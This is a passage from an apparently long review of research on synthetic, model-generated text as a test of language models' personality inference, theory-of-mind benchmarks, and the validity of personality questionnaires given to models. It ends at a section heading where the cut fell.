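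Claude Opus 4.6 turned each participant's scores into a character description of about 1,000 words, adding facts the person had mentioned in conversation and a brief description of their appearance on webcam. GPT-4.1 then played this character in a 24-question life-story interview about early memories, key scenes and plans for the future, producing a story of roughly 8,000 words. Finally, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the story and filled in the 60 HEXACO items for its narrator.

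The recovered scores correlated with the participants' own at an average of r = 0.750 across the six traits. The correlation was highest for extraversion (0.825) and lowest for conscientiousness (0.682). For comparison, when people take a longer version of the HEXACO twice, 13 days apart, the typical correlation is 0.887. Published studies of human-written text report correlations of about 0.37 to 0.53, though Wigler and colleagues warn that the two kinds of result aren't directly comparable.

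The team ruled out several trivial explanations. They searched the stories for near-copies of questionnaire items and found none. To check that the match didn't depend on biographical details, they had a model remove these from the character descriptions. Models then had to pick the right description for each story from a set of five. Two of them succeeded 79% of the time, against 20% for guessing. A third reached 95%, but it had also removed the details, so the team treats 79% as the main result. They also tried OLMo as a scorer, because its public training data doesn't include PARSEL. It still reached 0.611, which makes it unlikely that the scorers had memorised the participants.

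None of these controls addresses circularity. The questionnaire answers came from real people, but the answers reached the stories only through the prompt, so the label still caused the text. Masked matching confirms that the prompting worked and that the stories expressed personality through more than names and jobs.

Several of the study's results support the second premise. Average recovery ranged from 0.64 to 0.74 across the ten models that wrote stories. One of them, Mercury 2, generates text by a quite different method from the others, so the team infers that the associations between personality and language come from training data. Two scorers from different companies also distorted the scores in almost the same pattern (r = 0.994), which the team attributes to shared training. Wigler and colleagues acknowledge that their design tests whether information about personality survives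 being turned into a story, not whether natural human text contains as much of it.

### The same people in real conversation

The study also reports how well scores from real conversations matched the questionnaire for 248 of the participants, so readers can compare three kinds of text about the same people.

| Text scored | People | Statistic | Range over the six traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character description, about 1,000 words | 290 | Pearson's r | 0.839 to 0.907 |
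| Generated life story, about 8,000 words | 290 | Pearson's r | 0.682 to 0.825 |
| Real conversations, three minutes each | 248 | Spearman's ρ | 0.046 to 0.418 |

Spearman's ρ is a rank correlation, which compares the order of people's scores and ignores the distances between them. Even the best-recovered trait in conversation had a correlation well below that of the worst-recovered trait in the stories. This comparison can't establish how much easier it is to recover traits from synthetic text than from human text.

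The conversation figures appear only in a chart caption, and Wigler and colleagues don't explain in the paper or its appendices how they computed them, so it is unclear which model scored the conversations or whether it read each person's conversations together or one at a time. The change of statistic and the smaller sample probably contribute less to the drop than the conversations themselves. In three minutes, two people cooperating on a task can each say only a few hundred words, and they have little reason to talk about their childhoods. An 8,000-word life story by a real person might reveal far more. The study has no such stories from these participants, so it can't separate the effects of synthetic origin, length, topic and setting.

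Some evidence suggests that the stories resemble how the participants behave. Wigler and colleagues had models rate stories and conversations for ten features, such as warmth, humour and vulnerability, then checked whether participants whose generated stories were high in a feature also showed more of it in conversation. All ten correlations were positive, with an average of 0.184 and a maximum of 0.268, for vulnerability. The researchers describe nine of them as significant, but only five meet the threshold of p = 0.005 that they had set to allow for running ten tests: vulnerability, agency, emotional valence, dominance and emotional intensity.

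Even these five links may exist only because the character descriptions included facts from the same conversations. Someone who told a partner about a difficult year, for example, might receive a story about a difficult year. But the models that rated the conversations agreed only moderately (intraclass correlation 0.483), and unreliable ratings tend to make real links look weaker. The most reasonable interpretation is that the stories have a weak connection to behaviour, of uncertain size.

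Relative to the average, sentence length varied about fourteen times as much between real speakers as between the stories' generated narrators. Transcripts of short conversations are bound to be uneven, but GPT-4.1 evidently wrote sentences of similar length for narrators with very different personalities. A test that used only such stories would never include a talkative person who writes tersely.

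### Default personalities

Text from language models also tends towards a particular personality, whatever the prompt asks for. When Wigler and colleagues gave three models the HEXACO with no profile, the models scored close to the maximum of 5 on honesty-humility and conscientiousness, but only 1.0 to 1.3 on emotionality, where the human average is 3.29. Life stories written without a profile were less extreme, but their narrators still scored 4.4 to 4.8 on honesty-humility, compared with 3.43 for people. Adding a participant's profile moved the stories' scores towards that person's, but not all the way. The correlation of 0.750 doesn't reflect this bias, because r stays the same if every story's honesty-humility score is too high by the same amount.

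Models differ in which traits they fail to express. The four older models tested by Molchanova and colleagues had the most trouble with neuroticism. Nearly half the texts written for that trait showed no detectable sign of it, and most of the models tended to produce calm characters even when prompted for anxious ones. When prompted for a middling score on a trait, the models often produced a high or low one. In a more recent study, *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), prompts clearly changed openness and neuroticism but had less effect on conscientiousness and agreeableness.

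The same tendency can affect text that people wrote and a model then revised. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) compared people's own writing with language models' versions of it. The models' versions made the writers seem somewhat more open and agreeable than they were, and clearly less extraverted. Having a model tidy up or paraphrase real posts for a benchmark may therefore alter the evidence they give of their writers' personalities.

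These defaults weaken the claim that synthetic text comes with known labels. The researcher knows which trait the prompt specified, but not whether the text shows it. If a model is given the label "highly neurotic" and writes about a calm person, a scorer that correctly describes the text will be marked wrong.

### Caricature

When a model does follow the prompt, it may exaggerate the persona. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposes a way to measure this kind of caricature. It defines a caricature as a simulation that is recognisably different from an ordinary response and also exaggerates the features that set the persona apart. The method compares texts from three kinds of prompt. The first specifies a persona and a topic, such as a nonbinary person discussing computers and electronics. The second gives the same topic but an unspecified "person", and the third gives the persona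 but no topic.

First, a classifier tries to tell the texts with both persona and topic from the texts by an unspecified person. If it can't, there is no caricature. Otherwise, the researchers find the words that distinguish persona-only texts from topic-only texts, and use them to draw an axis from "all topic" to "all persona". They measure how closely each set of texts aligns with this axis and calculate

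exaggeration = (target − topic only) / (persona only − topic only)

Values range from near 0, when the text reads like anyone's answer about computers, to near 1, when it is about the persona instead of the topic. In the published example, GPT-4 wrote as a nonbinary speaker and mostly discussed identity and activism. Caricature was most likely for political and marginalised groups, and for general, uncontroversial topics. The study tested demographic groups, not personality traits, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But an ordinary day is also a general topic, and a model writing an essay about one may fill it with signs of introversion for lack of other material.

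In a later study, *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models the answers of 816 Chinese participants to a 20-item Big Five questionnaire and had the models answer nine other questionnaires as each person would. The models reproduced the pattern of correlations between the scales but exaggerated their strength. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the slope of the simulated correlations against the human ones was 1.42, so a correlation of 0.30 among people would become roughly 0.43 in the simulation.

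Liu and colleagues don't regard the amplified correlations as a defect. People answer questionnaires with some random error, which weakens the correlations between scales, and the team argues that models filter out this error and act as idealised participants. In support, the models that amplified the correlations most also predicted individuals' scores best. This explanation is plausible, but real people's answers contain random error, and a benchmark built from idealised participants doesn't test whether a scorer can handle it.

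Simulated people can also answer less consistently than real ones. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), the model Qwen came closest to the human distribution of answers on one Big Five questionnaire, but in another sample it contradicted itself on opposing personality statements three times as often as people did (0.24 against 0.08). *The Personality Trap* (2026) found that exaggerating a persona's traits made its answers less consistent on two scales.

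Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, directly compared the behaviour of people and models. They took 248 text disputes in which two people played the buyer and seller of a sports jersey, then had pairs of models act out the same dispute with personality profiles drawn from the human distribution. Among people, no trait significantly predicted how many points a negotiator won, but in all three models tested, more agreeable negotiators won fewer points.

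The researchers may have introduced part of this apparent stereotype about pushovers. They made an apology matter more or less to each simulated negotiator depending on its agreeableness, and the value placed on an apology counts toward the score. Trait effects were also not always stronger in the models than in people. People high in neuroticism were less likely to accept an offer, but none of the models showed this pattern. The simulated negotiators were assigned the right mix of personalities, but their traits affected different parts of the negotiation than people's did.

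### Where synthetic text is useful

These problems concern the inference from a score on synthetic text to an ability to judge real people's personalities. Synthetic text is well suited to several other purposes, including controlled tests. A researcher can fix the topic, length and events of a story, change one trait in the prompt, and check whether a scorer's estimate of that trait changes while its estimates of the other four stay the same. Real authors can't provide this control because they can't change one of their own traits and rewrite the text. Wigler and colleagues used this kind of control to find where information was lost. Scoring the character descriptions directly gave an average correlation of 0.882, and turning them into stories lowered it to 0.750.

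Failures on synthetic text can be particularly informative, because a model that misses extraversion in stories written to display it is unlikely to find it in an interview. This holds only if the stories do display extraversion, which human readers can check beforehand. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, a majority vote among readers identified the assigned level of extraversion in 84% of 32 GPT-4 stories and the assigned level of agreeableness in 69%.

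Another advantage is privacy, since researchers who study how easily a model can guess someone's private details may not want to use real people's posts. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024) uses posts written from the viewpoint of fictional characters, and human readers judged whether a real person had written them. Posts that passed this test would be realistic in style, but they might not reveal personal details in the way real posts do. Synthetic text also isn't automatically private. The life stories drew on real people's questionnaire answers, conversations and webcam images, although Wigler and colleagues state that the stories contain no directly identifying information.

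Synthetic text can also enlarge a training set, and circularity matters less here as long as the final test uses human text. Alsadhan's Arabic classifier improved from 0.45 to 0.66 on human writing when its training data included model-written texts. The English emotion classifier got slightly worse, from 0.77 to 0.71, perhaps because it already had plenty of human examples. *PAT* (2026), a system for detecting depression on social media, varies the wording of its training data by turning each real post into ten versions, each written to suit a different Big Five personality. The label for depression severity still comes from the original post.

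In other projects the assigned personality is itself the goal, as when a game designer wants a reckless, cheerful innkeeper who doesn't need to match a real person. Klinkert, Buongiorno and Clark (2024), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLMs to Emulate Realistic Human Personalities*, asked models to answer a questionnaire in character for 20 personality profiles. GPT-4's answers were closest to the requested profile 74% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. They tested only questionnaire answers, so a designer would still have to check whether the character's dialogue fits the profile.

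Researchers who study a model's internal workings can use invented people too. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.3 answered a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano. The researchers used the answers to help look for patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to traits. They write that answers from a human population would have been ideal. But they were studying how the model represents personality, so its idea of Tony Soprano is relevant evidence even if real mob bosses would answer differently.

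## Invented stories as tests of mental-state inference

Invented text causes fewer problems when the question is about a character rather than the author, because the plot can determine the correct answer. Most theory-of-mind benchmarks rely on this.

### A false-belief story

Psychologists use *false-belief tasks* to test whether children understand that other people can believe something false. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote new versions for adults and for GPT-3, an early large language model. In one story, Sean puts a book in a box and goes to the kitchen. While he is out, Anna moves the book to a basket. Sean comes back to read the book, and the person or model taking the test completes a sentence about where he thinks it is.

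In one test story, Sean sees a book in a box and leaves the room. Anna then moves the book to a basket, and nobody tells Sean. The model is asked where Sean thinks the book is, and the correct answer is the box. In the control version, Sean watches Anna move the book before he leaves, so the correct answer is the basket. Both versions mention each location twice, so a model can't find the answer by counting mentions.

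Nothing outside the story can change the answer. A real Sean might have heard Anna through the door, known that she always puts books in the basket, or forgotten where he left this one. To find out what he believed, a researcher would have to ask him or watch where he looked.

Even when a question has one correct answer, a mistake can have several causes. Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people online and excluded nearly half, mostly for wrong answers to simple questions about where the object was. The rest chose the expected location 82.7% of the time, compared with 74.5% for GPT-3. Some of those who chose the wrong location probably understood false beliefs but had read the story carelessly.

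### Three ways to write the stories

The simplest method is to generate stories from templates. Trott and colleagues wrote twelve templates and made sixteen versions of each by varying whether the character sees the object being moved, the order in which the locations appear, and the wording of the last sentence. This gives the researcher precise control, but all 192 passages have the same plot. A model trained on that plot may have learned that the answer is usually the first hiding place. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that false-belief tests and their answers are widely available online, so most models have probably seen some in training.

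A second method is to have a language model write the text. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) used an early OpenAI model to write 256 conversations that characters join and leave. In one, Kailey goes to get coffee while her friends discuss Linda's new golden retriever. A model asked what breed Kailey thinks the dog is should answer that she doesn't know. Circularity is less of a worry here than in generated personality text, because the answer depends on who was present, not on the generator's idea of what an introvert sounds like. But generated text can contain mistakes. Crowd workers checked the answers to one type of question, and the team removed the roughly 8.6% of question sets that the workers marked as wrong.

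Researchers can also write all the questions themselves. For *ToMBench*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) took ideas from social-media posts and wrote 2,860 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. These cover eight established psychological tests and 31 abilities, such as recognising white lies, hints and mixed emotions. In one story, Mike wins a piano competition and his brother praises him. The model must choose what Mike probably feels (proud) and, in a separate question, why he might feel guilty instead (he made a serious mistake and fears that others will notice).

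The plot doesn't settle these answers as firmly as it settles where Sean will look, since a real winner might feel relieved or embarrassed. ToMBench treats the answer its authors agreed on as correct. One author answered the questions another had written, the two discussed any differences, and a third joined if they couldn't resolve them. The reported agreement of 99.4% was measured after these discussions, so it doesn't show how often people would agree independently. Twenty graduate students who took the test matched the official answers 85.4% of the time.

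ToMBench also covers many abilities thinly, with a minimum of 20 questions for each. If a model gets 16 out of 20 right, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, which is too wide to rank most models on a single ability.

### Shortcuts and altered stories

A model can often answer correctly without working out what a character knows. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an early dispute that shows how hard this is to rule out. The psychologist Michal Kosinski used forty newly written false-belief tasks to prevent memorised answers, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman then altered such tasks so that the character no longer had a false belief. In one original task, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", so a character who finds it expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the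 popcorn. GPT-3.5 failed many of these altered tasks after passing the originals.

This is good evidence that GPT-3.5 was following a familiar pattern. But a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag, so it may have failed to infer what transparency implies rather than misunderstood belief.

Stories can also reveal the answer. If the narrator mentions that Carlos didn't see the apple move, the reader has little left to infer. Kim and colleagues chose conversations partly because people rarely provide such hints when they talk. They also wrote wrong answers that reused many words from the conversation, to catch models that only matched words, and put the same question in several formats. A model that answers one format correctly and another wrongly has what they call "illusory" theory of mind. Models from 2023, including GPT-4, did far worse than graduate students. After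 fine-tuning, a small model did better than the students on some question types, but it was still much worse than they were at answering a whole set consistently.

Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, searched for stories that models would get wrong. Their program, ExploreToM, records what each character knows after every event and computes the answers from that record. It then tries different sequences of events and pursues those on which a chosen model makes the most mistakes. Accuracy fell as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama 3.1 70B.

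These figures are the lowest results from 18 kinds of story, and GPT-4o's accuracy on the others was as high as 77%. The program also selected the stories because the models failed on them, so the scores don't measure how often a model would fail on ordinary ones. They do show that models of 2024 had serious weaknesses that a fixed set of stories could miss. Many of the errors were in keeping track of simple facts, such as where an object was at some point in the story.

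One shortcut still appears in recent work on small models. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested Olmo 2, an open model, on the stories from the GPT-3 experiment at many stages of its training. At the end of the main training stage, the 13-billion-parameter version beat chance on false-belief stories only when the last sentence contained a word like "thinks". When the sentence described the character looking for the object instead, the model did worse than chance. Later training improved this result.

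The word "thinks" also tended to make the model predict the old location for characters who knew the truth, even the one who had moved the object. Writers often use "she thinks" to introduce a mistaken belief, so the model may have learned to treat "thinks" as a sign of error. Larger models seem to rely more on the plot. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study of 41 open models in which sensitivity to what characters know increased with model size.

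### StorySim and the models of 2026

*Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) introduces StorySim, a program designed to keep models from relying on memorised stories. The researcher specifies the characters, the rooms and how they connect, the length of the story, and a few key events with their positions. The program fills in everything else at random and turns each event into a plain sentence, such as "Bob enters room_2."

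A typical story has eight characters and 100 events. Bob and Alice meet in one room, and Bob sees Alice leave for a second room. Later, Alice moves to a third room without Bob's knowledge. The question is where Bob thinks Alice is, and the answer is the second room. A harder, *second-order* question is where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. The researchers can vary the number of events between the move Bob saw and the move he missed to check whether models just name Alice's latest location. They found no significant sign of this. A more common mistake was to name the room where the two characters first met.

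GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 both scored 100% on a five-event version of the best-known false-belief story, in which Anne hides Sally's toy. They scored 75% and 87%, respectively, on random stories of the same length. Twelve students new to the task averaged 96% on StorySim questions.

The most useful part of the design is a matched control. For the same story, the researchers also ask where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the room with her. This question has the same answer but doesn't mention anyone's beliefs. A model that fails both versions has probably lost track of the events, while a model that fails only the belief version has trouble specifically with questions about beliefs.

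Getachew and Saparov ran this comparison on GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the Qwen 3.5 models in the first half of 2026, using 100 second-order stories. Every model did much worse on the belief questions than on the factual ones. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4, released years apart, differed by only 9 percentage points on the belief questions. In a separate comparison of four kinds of task, every model scored lowest on inferring goals, such as working out which character Bob is trying to follow from room to room.

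So the weakness wasn't confined to the models of 2023, at least on long and monotonous stories. But the gap between the two kinds of question may exaggerate the difficulty of reasoning about belief, because only the factual question points the model to the event that matters. GPT-5.4 also got 19 of the factual questions wrong and answered the belief version of 10 of those correctly, so the factual question isn't always the easier of the two.

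In the earlier experiments, GPT-4 often replied that it didn't have enough information, and R1 sometimes ran out of room for its reasoning while listing who had gone where. Some of the errors were responses like these rather than wrong beliefs. The test also involved following 100 movements between identical rooms, which few real conversations require.

### Whether theory of mind is one ability

A single theory-of-mind score makes sense only if the tests behind it measure the same thing. Psychologists check this through *convergent validity*, which is how closely different tests of one ability agree. Trott and colleagues reviewed the evidence for human tests, which include false-belief stories, explanations of odd behaviour, photographs of people's eyes, and films of moving shapes. People who do well on one test often don't do well on another, and some tests fail to predict social behaviour.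 Some tests do agree, however. For example, scores on a test based on a short story correlate with scores on the eyes test.

Low correlations don't prove that the abilities are separate. Most adults are expected to pass simple false-belief tasks, and scores that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything. Still, the evidence gives little reason to expect a model that can follow the story about Sean's book to also notice sarcasm or embarrassment.

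Models' results also vary by task. In ToMBench, GPT-4 beat the students on false-belief questions but scored about ten points lower overall. Chen and colleagues attribute the false-belief result to the many similar stories available for training and to the strict template they used. In StorySim, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best model on three of four tasks and the worst on second-order beliefs. A model's average score therefore depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark includes.

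Researchers also disagree about what a pass would mean for a model. In one view described by Trott and colleagues, researchers who credit infants and apes with understanding beliefs because of their behavior should treat a model the same way. In the opposite view, a program with no body or social life can't understand beliefs, so its success only shows that the test is faulty. A third possibility is that the test is valid for people but not for models, because the two reach the answer in different ways. Trott and colleagues don't choose between these views. They suggest varying the tests widely, since a shortcut that works on one kind of story is unlikely to work on all of them. That seems right, and it means that no single benchmark of invented stories can show whether a model understands beliefs.

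### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent's behaviour, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to respond sensibly to that behaviour. Someone may have the first without the second, for example by recognising that a friend is bored but continuing to talk about the same subject. They argue that most benchmarks test only literal theory of mind. The distinction matters less when testing people, because researchers can usually assume that a person who makes a prediction will also act on it.

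They measure the functional kind by *regret*, the reward a player loses by not making the best response to its partner:

regret = sum over all rounds of (reward from the best response − reward received)

The simplest experiment was 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, the best response is paper, and a player who chooses at random scores an average of 1 point less per round than one who always plays paper. The researchers also asked each model to predict the opponent's next move, and calculated how well it would have done if it had acted on its predictions.

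| Player | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |

Llama 2 70B predicted nearly every move of an opponent who always played rock, but played little better than chance itself. The models tested are now several generations old, so these figures don't describe current ones. They do show that a language model can predict an opponent's moves and still fail to use those predictions when choosing its own, which a benchmark of questions about stories would never reveal. The experiment tells us less about mental-state inference, because a player can beat this opponent without working out what it believes.

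A game by Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, does require players to consider what the other knows. Each of two models receives a profession and the same four words, and they have to choose the same word without communicating. One word fits each profession, one loosely fits both, and one is a common word unrelated to either. A nurse and a pilot might see "syringe", "cockpit", "uniform" and "time". The best choice depends on who knows what:

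- If both know each other's profession, they should choose the shared word, "uniform".
- If only the nurse knows the other's profession, both should choose "cockpit", because the pilot can't know that "syringe" or "uniform" would suit the nurse.
- If neither knows, both should ignore their own profession and choose "time".

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two conditions, whether or not the prompt told it to reason about its partner. In the third, it did poorly without that instruction. Most of the other models succeeded only about 20–30% of the time when one player knew more than the other. They often chose as though the partner shared their private information.

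Two players who chose at random would both hit the expected word about 6% of the time, so the weaker models weren't just guessing. Most of them were small, with 1 to 31 billion parameters, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only full-size frontier model in the group. Gemini also had the advantage of having written the ten scenarios. The number of games implies that each model played with a copy of itself, which makes coordination easier because both players make the same associations. The result is still strong evidence that at least one 2026 model can act on differences in knowledge, not just answer questions about them.

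### What invented stories can support

Defenders of constructed stories can reply that stories give researchers control that interviews can't. A researcher can change whether Sean sees the book being moved and leave nearly everything else the same, and the correct answer will change. If a model's answer changes accordingly, across many plots and wordings, the best explanation is that the model is tracking what Sean knows. Real conversations seldom allow this test because researchers can't be certain who heard what.

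This defence is sound, and it supports the claim that a model can follow who has what information in a text and work out from that what they should expect. This skill is useful when, for example, a model summarises a family's messages and has to take into account that the grandmother hasn't heard about the diagnosis.

Success on invented stories doesn't support a claim that a model can infer real people's mental states, although some researchers treat it as if it does. Li and colleagues, in their survey of psychological measurement, review results on false-belief tasks, ToMBench and similar tests, and conclude that models' theory of mind is good enough to support trait inference and symptom screening under controlled conditions. They add that these abilities are fragile and can't replace validated tests. But even a perfect score on such stories wouldn't show that a model can infer a depressed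 patient's state. That state doesn't follow from a list of events the patient witnessed, and the patient may have reasons to hide it.

### Asking people what they were thinking

In the 1990s, the psychologist William Ickes and colleagues developed a method that checks guesses about real people's thoughts and feelings against those people's own reports. In the procedure described in *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect*, researchers record two people in conversation, and each then watches the recording alone. At marked points, each writes down what they were thinking or feeling and guesses what the other wrote, without seeing it. Independent judges then compare each guess with the other person's report to score the guesser's *empathic accuracy*.

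An inference about what someone was thinking has to be checked against that person's own report. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* explains that friends can provide a second opinion on someone's personality, but nobody else has direct access to a passing thought. Some researchers now prefer to call the skill of inferring thoughts "inferential accuracy", because it need not be used kindly. *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* gives the example of a poker player who uses it to take an opponent's money.

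People find it hard to guess what someone else is thinking, even someone they know well. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, judges gave each guess 0 points if its content differed from the real thought, 1 if it was similar and 2 if it was essentially the same. Men guessing their partners' thoughts earned an average of about 20% of the possible points.

In *Reading between the lines*, Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini transcripts of videos in which people told emotional stories from their own lives. The models recognised both positive and negative emotions at least as accurately as 127 students who either read the transcripts or watched the videos. This fits the earlier finding that models came closer than crowd annotators to the emotions authors reported. However, someone telling an emotional story is likely to make the feeling fairly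 plain, and recognising a feeling is easier than guessing the content of a thought.

*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected people's thoughts during ordinary chatbot use. Its 1,058 participants, recruited online, each chose two everyday tasks and spent up to ten minutes on each with one of 20 models. As they chatted, they wrote notes, which the chatbot couldn't see, on why they had sent a message or what they thought of a reply. One user's opening message reads like a routine request for help preparing for a trip, but their note shows that they are an inexperienced traveller and anxious about going abroad.

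GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then tried to infer the notes from the conversations. Another model scored each guess from 1 to 5 for similarity in meaning. The average was 2.93 for the reasons behind messages and 2.54 for reactions to replies, so the guesses usually matched the real thoughts only in part. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been nearly perfect in two conditions of the word game, scored 3.02 and 2.87. The two scales aren't comparable, but the results show that a high score on a constructed task guarantees little about how well a model can infer what real users think.

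A score of 5 may be impossible for anyone. Users can send the same message for different reasons, and the right one may depend on something the user never mentioned. The comparison included no human guessers, so it can't show whether people would have done better, but the couples' results suggest they might not have.

The notes do seem to contain real information about the users. When the same three models predicted a user's next message, access to the notes raised their average score from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100, again as judged by a model. But users could report only thoughts they were aware of, and Jin and colleagues warn that having to write thoughts down may have sharpened or exaggerated them.

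## Tests of a model's own personality

Researchers testing how well a model reads people can check its answers by asking those people what they were thinking or how they see themselves. They have no such check when the model is the subject. A woman who rates herself as talkative can draw on years of parties and meetings, but a model's self-rating is just more text from the same program, and researchers have no independent reason to think it reflects how the model behaves. The rating is useful only if it predicts something else the model does, such as how much it writes or whether it gives way when a user disagrees.

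### Three ways to test a model

The simplest method is to give the model a personality questionnaire written for people. Researchers show it one item at a time, often each in a new conversation, ask for a number from 1 to 5, and score the answers as they would a person's.

A second method turns questionnaire items into situations. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) introduces *TRAIT*, a test of 8,000 multiple-choice questions. They were built from 71 items in two human questionnaires, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and another that covers narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. GPT-4 expanded the items into 1,600 descriptions of personality, then combined these with everyday situations from a large database of common-sense knowledge. For each scenario it wrote four answers, two typical of someone high in the trait and two typical of someone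 low in it. In one scenario, a person who walks to clear their mind finds the walks less peaceful when friends come along, and asks what to do. Advice to walk alone counts as low extraversion, and advice to keep the walks sociable counts as high.

Two psychology professionals checked 200 of TRAIT's questions and identified the intended trait level of the answers 97.5% of the time. When eight models could answer freely, they refused about half of the items from human questionnaires but only 3% of TRAIT's. However, about a third of their answers to TRAIT's Big Five questions changed when the options were reordered.

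To test validity, Lee and colleagues told models to be high or low in a trait and checked whether their scores moved accordingly. For the Big Five, the scores did so in 77.5% of cases with TRAIT and 45% with the original questionnaire. TRAIT scores therefore reflect instructions fairly well, but this check doesn't show that a model's choices on the test predict what it does in open conversation without such instructions.

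In the third design, observers talk with a model or read its replies, then rate its personality. In *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) made 500 chatbots by giving GPT-4o one of 100 personality descriptions and one of five jobs, such as planning trips or offering social support. Each of 500 people worked with one chatbot and then rated it on a 15-item Big Five questionnaire. The chatbots also rated themselves on three questionnaires.

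The chatbots' scores on the three questionnaires agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.85. The scores agreed less with users' ratings, at about 0.58 for agreeableness and below 0.5 for the other four traits. Users rated chatbots that taught a subject almost equally conscientious whether their prompts asked for high or low conscientiousness (4.20 and 4.17 out of 5). Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because only one person rated each chatbot. A short lesson also gives a chatbot few chances to be disorganised.

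### The evidence in favour of questionnaires

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues make the most thorough case that questionnaires can work on models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, and 11 tests of related characteristics such as aggression and creativity. To get many sets of answers from each model, they used 1,250 versions of the prompt, combining 50 short biographies with different wordings of the instructions.

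They then checked whether the two Big Five questionnaires agreed. For PaLM 62B, a Google model not trained to follow instructions, scores for the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.05. The correlation was 0.87 for a version of the same size with that training, and 0.90 for both the largest version and GPT-4o. In the larger models with that training, agreeableness was also linked to lower aggression, and openness was linked to greater creativity, as in people.

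This is good evidence that larger models answer questionnaires coherently. But the tests of aggression and creativity were also questionnaires, and the same model answered them given the same biographies. A model that has learned from text that cooperative people rarely start fights can produce the expected correlation without being cooperative. Serapio-García and colleagues themselves suggest that the abilities behind language understanding and following instructions help produce these patterns.

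They also asked models to write social-media posts, which is closer to ordinary behaviour, and found that the requested personality affected the posts. *MindShift* (2025) reports a similar effect on the MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire, where large models' scores moved in the requested direction at least 95% of the time. Both results show that models can follow a description of a personality, but they provide little evidence about a model that hasn't been given one.

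### Agreeing with opposite statements

A respondent who agrees with both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted" isn't describing a consistent personality. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) looked for this *agreement bias* in three models and in the answers of just over a million people. They reversed the scores for items like the introversion one, then measured the remaining gap between the two kinds of item. A consistent respondent scores about 0, and one who strongly agrees with everything scores 4. People averaged close to 0, while GPT-4 scored 0.6 and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored 1.5. GPT-4's bias was larger than 89% of people's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

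Those models are old, but Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found the same kind of problem in 56 newer ones, including GPT-5.4. They separated each respondent's trait from *response bias*, a tendency to choose one end of the scale whatever the item says. If F is the average answer to items that raise the trait score and R is the average answer to items that lower it, then

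trait = midpoint + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − midpoint

Suppose someone answers 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool" on a scale from 1 to 5. The formulas give a neuroticism score of 4 and a bias of 0. A model that answers 4 to both gets a neuroticism score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1.

Among 20,993 people, those who agreed more with the worried statements tended to agree less with the calm ones (r = −0.82), whereas models that agreed more with the worried statements also tended to agree more with the calm ones (r = +0.68). Across the five traits, response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people.

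Response bias can make a poor test look reliable. A model that prefers high numbers gives similar answers throughout a test with few or no reversed items, and on such tests Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of consistency between items, reached 0.85 to 0.96. On tests with equal numbers of reversed and non-reversed items, alpha fell to around zero. The BFI-10 is balanced in this way, so a model that answers 4 to both extraversion items, one of which is reverse-scored, gets 4 + 2 = 6, the midpoint of the scale. A researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that the model was moderately extraverted.

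These results are less damaging for the most capable models. Only ten of the 56 models were proprietary, and these had less bias than the others. Their typical bias was no greater than a typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice a typical person's on openness and extraversion. The percentages also describe differences between models, so the share due to bias would be high if all models had similar personalities. Still, the finding means that a ranking of models on such a questionnaire can't be read as a ranking of their traits.

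### Whether the same score means the same thing

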